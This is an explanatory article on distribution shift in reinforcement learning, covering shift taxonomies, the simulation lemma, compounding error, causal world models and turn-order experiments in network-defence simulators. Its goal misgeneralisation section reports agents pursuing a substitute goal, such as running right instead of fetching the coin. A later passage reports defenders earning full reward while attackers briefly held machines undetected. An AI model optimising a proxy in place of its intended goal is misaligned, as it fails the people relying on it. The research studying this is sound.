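# Distribution shift and broken training assumptions in reinforcement learning deployment

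## What does a reinforcement learning agent's training take for granted?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Most agents learn in a simulator, whose builders decide in advance such things as who acts first and how the world responds to each action. An agent that did well in training can fail if deployment differs from what the builders assumed, and researchers discuss such differences as distribution shift. In *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to defend a simulated computer network in which the defender always acted before the attacker. It scored −17.2 on average, where 0 is the best possible score. When the attacker acted first, the same defender scored −72.7.

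### The agent and its environment

In the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a two-room flat, the agent is the robot's control program and the environment is everything else. By convention, the environment includes the robot's own motors and wheels, because the agent cannot change at will how they respond. The environment's state at each time step includes where the robot is, which patches of floor are dirty, and how much charge the battery holds. The camera turns part of that state into an observation, an image of what is ahead, and the agent picks an action, such as driving forward or returning to the dock. It picks according to its policy, usually a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each available action. The environment then moves to a new state and issues a reward, a single number. The designer might set a reward of +1 for each patch cleaned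 and −10 if the battery runs flat away from the dock.

An episode runs from one reset, with the robot docked and the floor dirty again, to some end point such as a clean floor or a dead battery. The return is the total reward from the episode, often with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to finish sooner. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected return. This expectation covers only episodes generated by the training environment, so the designer's choices shape the policy without being explicitly written into it.

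The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function and the discount factor. It is named for the Markov property, which holds when the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Whether it holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state omits the battery charge, the property fails, because the robot's risk of being stranded on the next move then depends on how long it has been driving. Murphy points out that one can always restore the property by adding the past to the state, though a state that stores its whole history soon becomes unwieldy.

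In an MDP, the agent can also see the entire state, but the vacuum cleaner can't. Its camera may show a doorway that looks the same in both rooms. Murphy gives a similar example of a maze, where the same picture of a door could come from many locations, each of which may require a different action. This is called partial observability, and a partially observable MDP (POMDP) accounts for it. The agent has to infer the rest of the state from its past observations and actions. In principle, it would keep a belief state, which is a probability for every state it might be in, and update it by Bayes' rule after each observation. Doing this exactly is intractable in general, so practical agents use the last few observations or a network with some memory.

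The network defender from the opening fits the same template. McFadden and colleagues used MiniCAGE, a simulator of a company network with 13 machines. At each step, the defender, or blue agent, receives six numbers per machine, 78 in all, which cover signs of attack, the attacker's apparent level of access, recent scanning and the decoys still available. Its actions include inspecting a machine, placing a decoy on it and restoring it to a clean state. All the rewards are penalties, so the highest possible score is 0: −0.1 for each compromised user machine, −1 each time the defender restores a machine, and −10 each time the attacker, or red agent, disrupts the critical server. The simulator deliberately hides 5% of the attacker's exploits from the defender's next observation. Defenders of real networks see even less, because an attacker may hold stolen credentials that no sensor reports.

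Of the 66 cybersecurity papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 40 left partial observability partly or wholly unaddressed. Designers can also introduce it by accident. Link, an agent that builds test inputs for cross-site scripting (an attack that makes a web page run the attacker's code), used a single feature in its 47-number state for several different HTML tags, so different inputs looked identical to the agent. When McFadden and colleagues gave each tag its own feature, the state grew to 53 numbers and the share of vulnerabilities found rose from 75.2% to 85.3% over 20 runs. The 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably (59.4–90.9 and 76.7–94.0), so the size of the gain is uncertain.

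### Five places where a change can enter

"Distribution shift" has meant different things to different authors. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, try to settle the matter by starting from a single time step and writing down the joint probability of everything that happens in it:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

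The factors follow the order of events. The environment, in state s, yields observation o, the agent takes action a, the environment moves to state s′, and reward r follows. The chain rule of probability would also let the next state and the reward depend on the observation. The factorization omits those dependencies because, given the true state and action, the camera image does not affect where the robot ends up. The action term includes s for generality, which does not mean that the agent can see the state.

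A separate mechanism produces each factor. Wibowo and colleagues define a distribution shift as a difference between the joint distributions before and after, for given policy parameters, and such a difference requires at least one of the five mechanisms to have changed:

- The initial-state distribution, p(s) at reset, governs how episodes begin. The owner moves the dock into the other room, and every run now starts there.
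- The observation mechanism, p(o | s), turns a state into what the agent receives. Dust settles on the lens, so the same room produces a blurrier picture.
- The policy implementation, p(a | s, o), is the way the learned policy actually runs. The manufacturer moves the same network to a cheaper chip that rounds its numbers more coarsely, and some close decisions now come out differently.
- The transition dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), say where an action leads. On a new thick carpet, the same motor command carries the robot less far.
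- The reward mechanism, p(r | s, a, s′), scores the outcome. The household has a new baby and now cares more about quiet than about speed, so the same cleaning run deserves a lower score.

The initial-state factor applies once per episode, and the dynamics produce the later states. The other four mechanisms act at every step.

Policy implementation is probably the least familiar of the five, but it describes ordinary engineering. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) reports that control policies with weights and internal signals stored in as few as 2 or 3 bits each could still match full-precision returns on simulated tasks, if training had allowed for the rounding. Rounding the inputs, however, could strongly affect the quality of the policy.

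Some changes are harder to classify than the vacuum cleaner example suggests. Wibowo and colleagues classify new wallpaper as a change in the initial state, even though it changes what the camera sees, because the wallpaper is part of the room at reset and the camera works as before. Lighting that moves during an episode counts as a change in dynamics. So does random noise on the motor commands, because a stands for the action the policy chose, before the noise. The classification of a change in another agent depends on whose perspective is modeled. From the defender's perspective, an attacker is part of how the network responds, so a new attacker is a change in dynamics, but in a model of both agents it is a change in one agent's policy.

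Distinguishing kinds of change matters because a policy that handles one kind may not handle another. A policy that works with a dusty lens may still fail on carpet. Rankings of learning methods may not carry over either. In the taxonomy paper's gridworld experiments, the change in dynamics that one algorithm recovered from best was the most harmful change for another.

### When the change happens

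The same carpet can cause two kinds of shift, depending on when it appears. If the buyer's flat had it all along and the simulator did not, conditions changed between training and deployment and are out-of-distribution (OOD). If the owner lays it after a year of use, conditions change during operation, which is non-stationarity. Wibowo and colleagues call these interaction regimes and add a combined one for cases such as a flat that differs from the simulator and then keeps changing. A full description of a shift includes both the regime and the mechanism that changed.

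The distinction matters in practice because a robot that encounters carpet on its first day has no earlier experience in that flat to compare with. If the carpet appears after a year of bare floors, the robot's own records cover the periods before and after the change, and a monitor or learning algorithm can use the difference.

An environment is non-stationary in this sense only when the rules that generate its states change, not whenever something in it moves. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. There is no shift while that rule holds, even though the states differ from step to step. Changing the rule to random or two-cell moves would create a shift. Similarly, there is no shift if a cat wanders about the flat exactly as the simulated cat did.

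### Learning updates and gaps in the data

The data an agent collects change a great deal as it learns. An early policy stays near the dock, while a later one reaches the far corner of the second room. Under the definition above, this is not distribution shift, because only the policy's parameters have changed and the five mechanisms have stayed the same. This is why Wibowo and colleagues separate the parameters from the conditions under which the policy runs. If parameter updates counted, every successful training run would be distribution shift from start to finish, and operators could no longer use the term to work out what to check.

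Gaps in a fixed dataset are a harder case, since here many researchers do use the term. In offline reinforcement learning the agent learns from a record of some other policy's behaviour and tries nothing out for itself. Suppose the vacuum cleaner learns from the logs of an older model that never went under the bed. Many algorithms learn by estimating Q(s, a), the return to expect after action a in state s, and they move each estimate towards a target:

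y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state, including those that never appear in the logs. Suppose the logs cover two actions, worth 5 and 6, and the network estimates 9 for an untried action that is really worth 2. The target uses the 9. An agent that could try the action would soon correct the estimate, but an offline agent has no data to correct it with, and the error passes backwards into the estimates for earlier states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the maximisation selecting the most optimistic error, and notes the further problem that the selected action may lie outside the data.

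*Beyond Static Datasets* (2026) uses "distributional shift" for the gap between the policy that collected the data and the policy that learns from them. Some such shift is unavoidable because, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes, the new policy has to differ from the old one to improve on it, and so it will visit different states. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the problem is especially severe when the policy is deployed without further interaction to correct its errors, and that the field's main response has been to treat unfamiliar actions pessimistically.

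The wider usage is reasonable, since either way the agent relies on estimates that nobody has checked, but the two problems need different remedies. More logs from the same flat will supply the missing data about the space under the bed, but the robot can't learn about the carpet from logs recorded before it was laid, however many there are. The two problems can also occur together, when old data are patchy as well as out of date.

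### Two changes that look like none

A shift may not be visible in what the agent observes. Wibowo and colleagues give a small example that fits the two-room flat. At first, the robot starts a run in the left room with probability 0.7 and in the right room with probability 0.3, and its camera shows the correct room. Then the two probabilities swap, and the camera begins to mirror its picture, which makes each room look like the other. The robot's first image therefore still looks like the left room with probability 0.7.

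At the start of each run, the camera reports "left" with probability 0.7 both before and after the shift. Before the shift, it reports "left" whenever the robot is on the left; afterwards, it does so whenever the robot is on the right. Anyone who logged only these first images would find the same proportions and conclude that nothing had changed. But no combination of true side and image that occurred before the shift can occur after it. For example, the probability of (left, "left") falls from 0.7 to 0, while that of (right, "left") rises from 0 to 0.7.

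Two mechanisms changed here, the initial state and the observation. Wibowo and colleagues argue that such changes can never cancel in the full joint distribution, as long as they affect situations that occur. In this case, changing the camera alters how each state looks but cannot restore how often the robot starts on the left. Changes only seem to cancel when part of the interaction is hidden, and the true state is usually hidden from a deployed agent. The robot's actions reveal the mirroring, because when it steers one way, the picture moves as if it had steered the other. Single images don't reveal the change, but a monitor that compares actions with their consequences might detect it. Even then, identifying which mechanism was responsible from the data alone remains an open problem.

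### Matching assumptions to components

Most assumptions in a simulator fit easily into one of the five components. Action order, the assumption that failed in the opening example, is part of the dynamics under Wibowo and colleagues' definition, because the same defensive action in the same network state leads to a different next state if the attacker has already moved.

The assumption that decisions are instant is harder to classify. In the usual setup, the environment waits while the agent computes, which *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) calls unrealistic. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the delay in the transition probabilities, which makes it part of the dynamics. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) leaves the MDP unchanged and redefines the agent as a procedure that takes time to run while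 the environment continues with a fallback action, which looks more like a matter of policy implementation. Late feedback may also break the Markov property, as *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) notes, because the latest observation describes a state that the environment has already left. The agent then needs to remember what it has done since that state.

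In security, perhaps the most important assumption is that the opponent stays fixed. McFadden and colleagues looked for changes over time that the 66 papers they reviewed had failed to address, and the most common was a change in the behaviour of other actors, such as the attacker.

Four of the six assumptions below are wholly or partly about the dynamics, so it is vague to call a policy "robust to changes in dynamics" without specifying which changes.

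| Assumption during training | Component it concerns | How deployment can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act in a fixed order | Transition dynamics | The attacker moves before the defender |
| Decisions are instant | Transition dynamics or policy implementation | The attack advances while the defender computes |
| The opponent keeps one strategy | Transition dynamics, from the defender's viewpoint | The attacker stops heading for the critical server and spreads across the network |
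| The dynamics stay constant | Transition dynamics | A software update changes what an exploit can do |
| Sensors are reliable | Observation mechanism | A logging service drops alerts |
| The goal stays the same | Reward mechanism | The organisation starts to weigh downtime more heavily |

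## Why can a small mismatch between training and deployment cause a large loss?

An agent acts many times in an episode, and each action affects the states it will act in later. A small error in the simulator can therefore cause losses at many steps. A standard result, the simulation lemma, bounds the total loss.

### The simulation lemma

Suppose the same policy runs in two environments, such as a simulator and a real flat, that have the same rewards but slightly different transition dynamics. Under this policy, P(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ in the first environment, and P̂(s′ | s) is the probability in the second. The L1 error, e, is the sum of the absolute differences between P and P̂ over all next states, taken at the state where that sum is largest. If the robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on a rug 1% of the time in the flat and never in the simulator,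 e is 0.02, because the probability of getting stuck is 0.01 higher in the flat and the probabilities of the other outcomes are 0.01 lower in total.

The value V(s) is the expected return from state s. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the lemma states that

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γeR / (2(1 − γ)²)

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a short proof for R = 1, and it works for any R. A state's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

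V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

Subtracting the same equation for V̂ cancels the rewards and leaves two terms:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first term is the cost of one wrong step. All values lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ). Subtracting the midpoint of that range from every value leaves the term unchanged, because the differences in probability sum to zero. No value is then further than R/(2(1 − γ)) from zero, so the term is at most γeR/(2(1 − γ)). The second term is an average of the same gap one step later. If D is the largest gap in any state, the second term is at most γD, and so

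D ≤ γeR / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

Solving for D gives the lemma. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much a single wrong step can reduce future reward, and the other reflects the number of steps at which this can happen.

Suppose a policy earns 1 per step in the simulator, for ever, and γ is 0.99. Its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. In deployment, each step also carries a 1% chance of falling into a trap, where the reward is zero from then on. The value now satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, which gives about 50. A mismatch of one percentage point has halved the return. The lemma allows a loss of up to 99. The result depends heavily on the discount factor:

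| γ | Value without the trap | Value with a 1% trap | Actual loss | Loss the lemma allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 909.0 | 9,990 |

Discounting has the same effect on value as a fixed chance, 1 − γ, that the episode ends at each step. Suppose deployment adds a 1% chance per step of falling into a trap where the agent earns no further reward. At γ = 0.9, the chance of ending is 10% per step, so the extra 1% has little effect. At γ = 0.999, it is 0.1%, so the trap cuts the useful part of the episode to about one-eleventh of its length on average.

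In the last row, the lemma allows a loss ten times larger than everything the policy could earn. Lobel and Parr trace this to the recursion in the proof, which lets a fresh share of probability go astray at every step until the total exceeds 100%. They instead track the overlap between the two distributions over states, which after t steps is at least (1 − e/2)ᵗ. With equal rewards scaled between 0 and 1, their bound is

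|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e/2))

For the trap at γ = 0.99, the bound is 49.7, which equals the actual loss, so no tighter bound is possible. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees must come from changing what developers train simulators to get right, rather than from further analysis of the gap.

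Both bounds give the worst-case loss, and the actual loss can be much smaller. If the slip sent the robot to an equally good spot, e would still be 0.02 but the loss would be zero. Because e is the largest error in any state, a serious mismatch in a room the policy never enters also raises the bound without causing any loss. Errors in the reward alone cause much less loss because they don't affect where the agent goes next. An error of 0.01 in every reward changes the value by at most 1 at γ = 0.99.

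The lemma also compares only a single policy's value in the simulator with its value in the real environment. A designer may want to know how much worse the simulator's best policy performs in the real environment than the best policy for that environment. Lobel and Parr show that this shortfall is at most twice the bound, since the simulator may overestimate the first policy's value and underestimate the second's.

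### Compounding error

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits a simulator's error about the reward at a given step into two parts. The response error is what the simulator gets wrong about the states the system actually reaches. The state-displacement error arises because the simulator predicts that the system will be in different states. The bound on the response error is the same at every step, but the bound on the state-displacement error grows as the real and simulated states drift apart. In the trap example, all of the error is state-displacement error. The simulator gives the correct reward for every state, but it predicts that the robot will certainly still be working after 100 steps, when the real probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

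Unlike the policy in that example, which does nothing wrong, real policies often do worse after a displacement because they have had little training in the states where they end up. Ross and Bagnell analysed this in 2010 for imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a person steers the vacuum cleaner through the flat many times, and a network learns to copy the steering. The network errs 1% of the time in the states the person visited. One error leaves the robot at an odd angle to a door frame. The recordings contain no such view because the person never steered that badly, so the network's next action is more likely to be wrong too.

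If each wrong action costs 1 and errors stayed independent, a run of T steps with error rate ε would cost εT on average. But in the worst case, an error at step t spoils all the remaining steps, T − t + 1 of them including the current one. Adding up over t gives a limit of

εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the run's length. Ross and Bagnell's own bound on the extra cost is T²ε. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, independent errors would cost 1. If the first error really does spoil everything after it, the expected cost is 37. The quadratic growth depends on the robot's failure to recover. If it always got back on course within k steps, each error would cost about k, and the total would again grow only in proportion to T. This is one reason for including recoveries from bad positions in the recordings.

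Learning from a fixed dataset has a similar problem, and the maximum in the training target makes it worse by selecting overestimates for actions the data never cover. The resulting policy favors those actions, which lead it to the parts of the environment where its estimates are least reliable. The errors also accumulate. If the maximum adds an overestimate of 0.1 at every update, the total grows to 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ), or 9.9 at γ = 0.99.

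The simulation lemma is of little help here because it needs a limit on the error for every state and action, and the data provide one only near the logged behaviour. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that adds a separate term for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Even modest differences accumulate over a run. Wibowo and colleagues describe a formula from offline learning that compares whole trajectories by multiplying the mismatch in dynamics and in policy at every step. If a new policy repeats the logged choice nine times out of ten, only 12% of its 20-step runs match the logged choices at every step.

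### Policies that differ only after training

A simulator can be accurate in every level it contains without determining how the agent should behave elsewhere. Several policies may then earn the same return in training but very different returns in deployment.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. With only a few training zoos, it can learn to read every training map perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy in training. If it reads only 80% of maps correctly in new zoos, it would do better there to look through the windows, although that was never the best choice in any zoo it trained on.

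The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the agent does not know how to read new maps. Ghosh and colleagues treat this ignorance as a form of partial observability. Updating a prior over possible MDPs with the training data gives a posterior probability for each one. In their "epistemic POMDP", every episode begins by drawing one MDP from this posterior. The agent sees the state as usual, but not which MDP it is in. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time.

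A good policy has to allow for being wrong. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by turning clothing image classification into a game in which the agent guesses an image's label, loses 1 for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing until it is right. They trained an agent with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. It could label the training images correctly on the first guess, but when it mislabeled a new image, it repeated the same wrong label indefinitely. Agents that guessed at random after an error, or worked through the labels in order of confidence, did as well as the DQN agent in training and better on new images. Suppose an agent labels 90% of new images correctly on the first guess. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that repeats a wrong guess forever loses 100 on that image, or 10 on average over all images. An agent that works through the ten labels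 loses at most 0.9 on average.

The comparison also explains why memory can help when the state appears fully visible, because earlier wrong guesses are evidence about which MDP the agent is in. Adding randomness to the policy is less reliable. Ghosh and colleagues prove that standard ways of encouraging random actions can still do arbitrarily badly, since the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation.

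Computing the full posterior is impractical for image-based tasks, so an algorithm called LEEP approximates it. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, with a penalty for disagreement, and combines them so that any action one policy favours remains likely. On four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP earned higher returns on new levels than PPO, a widely used training algorithm, in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of one game, a maze, PPO's return on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the untrained starting policy, and LEEP avoided this decline. The test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the experiment does not show how well LEEP performs under a change that the prior leaves out.

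### Goal misgeneralisation

Training can also leave it ambiguous what earns the reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

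Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays capable in the new environment but behaves as if it were optimising a different reward. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not teach the agent to prefer one over the other. To find out which substitute goal the policy had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic, a second network that estimates values during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so the two networks had learned different substitute goals from the same rewards.

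The trained agent reaches some of the moved coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A baseline that picked at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one example, it kept jumping at the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

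The substitute can also be a color rather than a location. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. This was a failure if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, but nothing in training had ruled out seeking yellow things.

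Even a few training levels that separate the two goals can help a great deal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) found that the required share of levels separating the goals varies by task. Agents were trained on three gridworld tasks, with such levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the total. Ordinary training on randomly generated levels kept producing the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two tasks and 1% in the third.

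They also prove why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals require different behaviour in 1% of training levels. A policy with the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 in average training return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may well accept it. If the goals require different behaviour in every deployment level, the same policy can lose the entire return. Methods that select the levels with the largest shortfall from the best possible return usually coped with rarer exceptions. However, one of them did worse than ordinary training in a task where the agent collects keys to open chests, which was one of the two tasks that had needed exceptions in about 10% of levels.

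Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity after training. Their algorithm used 50 of the new levels, without any reward, to produce two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. An agent that maximised the average of the two, much as the epistemic POMDP argument recommends, got the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person chose the correct candidate, the figure rose to 71.70%. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how it produced candidates that fit the problem so well.

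### What an agent must know to withstand every shift

In all of these failures, something that held in training was misleading about what causes what. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a sufficiently robust agent must learn these causal relationships. Robust here means having low regret under a large enough set of shifts, where regret is the amount by which a policy's expected score falls short of the best achievable. Such an agent's policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment, meaning a graph of which variables directly affect which, with the probabilities involved. For small regret, the error in those probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and with zero regret the model is exact.

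The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must label a machine "clean" or "compromised" and scores 1 for being right. The machine is clean with probability 0.7, which an outside observer does not know. The observer leaves the machine alone with probability q, otherwise forces it to be compromised, and tells the agent q. An optimal agent answers "clean" as long as 0.7q is above 0.5, so it switches at q = 5/7. From that switching point alone, the observer can calculate the probability that the machine is clean, 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7. If the observer repeats the test with a security patch removed and gets a different probability, the patch must affect whether the machine is compromised. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) uses the same numbers in an abstract example.

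The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not change the environment that determines its score. Labelling a machine fits this condition, but restoring one does not, and nor do most reinforcement learning tasks.
- Different environments call for different decisions. If one policy were best everywhere, an agent could be robust without knowing anything about causes.
- The agent has low regret under all mixtures of local interventions. A local intervention changes one variable without reference to the others, such as forcing a sensor to read zero. Few real agents could pass so broad a test, and Richens and Everitt expect those robust to fewer shifts to reveal only part of the causal model.
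- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the conclusion also holds for agents that manage without being told.
- The score's formula is known, and the variables include every common cause. Even then, the result holds for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a variable can matter without ever affecting the best decision.

The first assumption excludes MDPs in which actions affect later rewards by changing the state, such as the vacuum cleaner and network defender tasks. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version in which actions do affect the environment and applied it to POMDPs. Their method queries an agent that makes the optimal decision under each shift, a much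 higher standard than a trained network is likely to meet. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can pursue many new goals in one environment, rather than one goal in many environments.

These results don't mean that ordinary training will produce a causal model. An agent can't learn which causal model is correct if its training data fit several equally well. Suppose that in a defender's logs, alerts and compromised machines occur together, but nobody ever changed one and watched the other. Without further assumptions, an agent can't tell from those logs which causes which, however many it has. But it needs to know this to predict what happens when a software update silences the alerts. If compromises cause alerts, the machines remain just as compromised as before.

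An agent with a causal model can use it to plan under a shift it has not identified. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents shifts as interventions on the model, and the agent keeps a joint belief over the current state and the shift that may have occurred. The value function keeps the mathematical form that standard POMDP planners rely on, so the agent can still use those planners, provided its model includes the shift.

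## What happens when actions take effect in a different order or after a delay?

The network defender whose score fell from −17.2 to −72.7 faced the same machines and the same attacker throughout; only the order of moves within each time step changed. A simulator has to set that order because its clock advances in discrete steps and two actions in the same step can conflict. Real attackers don't take turns, so any order the builders pick is an assumption about deployment. Having an action take effect the moment the agent has seen the state is another such assumption.

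### The MiniCAGE network

McFadden and colleagues ran the experiment in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the simulator from the CAGE 2 challenge, a competition in automated network defence. The simulated network has 13 machines in three subnets, with firewalls between them. The user subnet has five ordinary machines, the enterprise subnet has three plus the defender's own machine, and the operational subnet has four, including the critical server. To reach that server, the attacker must go from the user subnet through the enterprise subnet.

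The attacker needs several moves to take over a machine. It scans a subnet to discover machines, probes one for services, exploits a service to get user-level access, and then escalates to full control. Once it controls the critical server, it can repeat the disruption that takes 10 points from the defender. The defender also loses 1 point for each compromised enterprise machine and 1 if the critical server is compromised.

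The defender has 53 possible actions, four for each machine plus the option of doing nothing. It can inspect a machine, place a decoy on it, restore it or remove the attacker's access to it. Removal works only while that access is at user level. A restore works at any stage but carries a penalty because it interrupts the machine's normal use.

### One time step under each order

Both sides choose their actions based on the state at the end of the previous step, before either action takes effect. The defender therefore never sees the attacker's current move when choosing its own, whichever goes first. The order only affects whether the attacker can change the network before the defender's action takes effect.

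Suppose the last observation showed that the attacker had just gained user-level access to an enterprise machine. The defender chooses to remove that access, and the attacker chooses to escalate.

- If blue moves first, the removal finds the machine exactly as the defender saw it. The attacker loses its access and has nothing left to escalate.
- If red moves first, the attacker already has full control when the removal arrives. The removal fails, the step ends with a compromised machine, and the defender now has to pay for a restore.

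The order also affects the feedback the defender receives. If the defender (blue) moves first, a successful exploit by the attacker (red) is still in place when the simulator calculates the reward and the next observation. If the attacker moves first, the defender may clean up a new compromise before the step ends, and neither the reward nor the observation will show it.

Published descriptions differ on which order is standard. McFadden and colleagues call blue-first the original order when they present the experiment, but say in their appendix that MiniCAGE resolves red's action first. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) gives red-first as the standard in CAGE 2. Anyone comparing scores across papers would need to check in the code which action resolves first.

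### Swapping the order in MiniCAGE

McFadden and colleagues trained defenders under red-first, blue-first and mixed (random) turn orders, and tested each defender under all three. The table gives average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

| Order in training | Tested red-first | Tested blue-first | Tested on mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-first | −15.8 (−16.7 to −14.8) | −21.0 (−23.1 to −19.0) | −18.3 (−19.6 to −17.0) |
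| Blue-first | −72.7 (−79.9 to −65.6) | −17.2 (−17.7 to −16.7) | −45.5 (−49.0 to −42.0) |
| Mixed | −28.4 (−31.2 to −25.6) | −19.9 (−20.6 to −19.2) | −24.6 (−26.2 to −22.9) |

The two orders are about equally hard for defenders that trained on them, with matched scores of −15.8 and −17.2. Changing the order after training lowers the red-first defender's score by about 5 points and the blue-first defender's by more than 55.

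McFadden and colleagues don't explain this asymmetry. The simulator's rules suggest a reason, though the experiment doesn't test it. A blue-first defender can rely on low-penalty, well-timed responses, such as removing an attacker who has not yet escalated or placing a decoy just ahead of an exploit. When red moves first, these responses come one move too late. A red-first defender has to learn responses that still work after the attacker has moved, mainly restoring machines, and those also work when blue moves first. They may just incur larger penalties than necessary, which would fit a loss of 5 points. The blue-first defender may also have had little practice with fully compromised machines, because in training it usually stopped the attacker earlier. Its mistakes would then compound, and five or six extra disruptions of the critical server would account for the whole loss. Counting each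 defender's actions under the unfamiliar order would show whether this explanation is right.

More surprisingly, the defender trained on both orders scores −24.6 when the order is random, worse than the red-first defender's −18.3. Both defenders receive the same observations and choose from the same actions, so the mixed-order defender could in principle have learned the red-first defender's policy, but its training didn't produce a policy that good. There are two possible explanations, both guesses. Random order may make the effect of each action harder to learn, because the same removal in the same situation sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. Or the blue-first half of the experience may have kept rewarding low-penalty responses.

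Knowing the order would not help the defender much. If the order stayed fixed within an episode and the defender knew it, the defender could use the specialist policy for that order and average about −16.5, less than 2 points better than the red-first defender scores without knowing it. For a designer who has to fix one order in MiniCAGE, the results in the table support choosing the one that is worse for the defender. These results come from only one simulator, though, and the advantage may depend on having an action like restoring that works at any stage.

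### Hidden compromises in Yawning Titan

Total reward, the usual measure of performance, does not reflect a compromise that begins and ends within one step. Bates and colleagues set out to count such compromises. Most of their experiments simulate a line of 2 to 50 machines in Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator. The attacker enters at a fixed machine and spreads from there. It attacks in 90% of steps, always successfully, and does nothing in the rest. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or, in the larger of two action sets, place a decoy.

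The ground truth score is the number of compromised machines partway through a step or at its end, whichever is larger, so a lower score is better. If the attacker takes a third machine and the defender then restores one of the three, the usual count at the end of the step is 2, but the ground truth score is 3. The simulator can calculate this score because it has access to the network's true state, access that the operator of a real network does not have.

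When the attacker moved first, defenders rewarded with +1 for every step that ended with a clean network earned the maximum of 100 per episode. But their ground truth score was 0.9, because the attacker held a machine at some point in 90% of steps and the defender restored it just before the reward was calculated. In a real network, an attacker might use that interval to copy data or steal a password.

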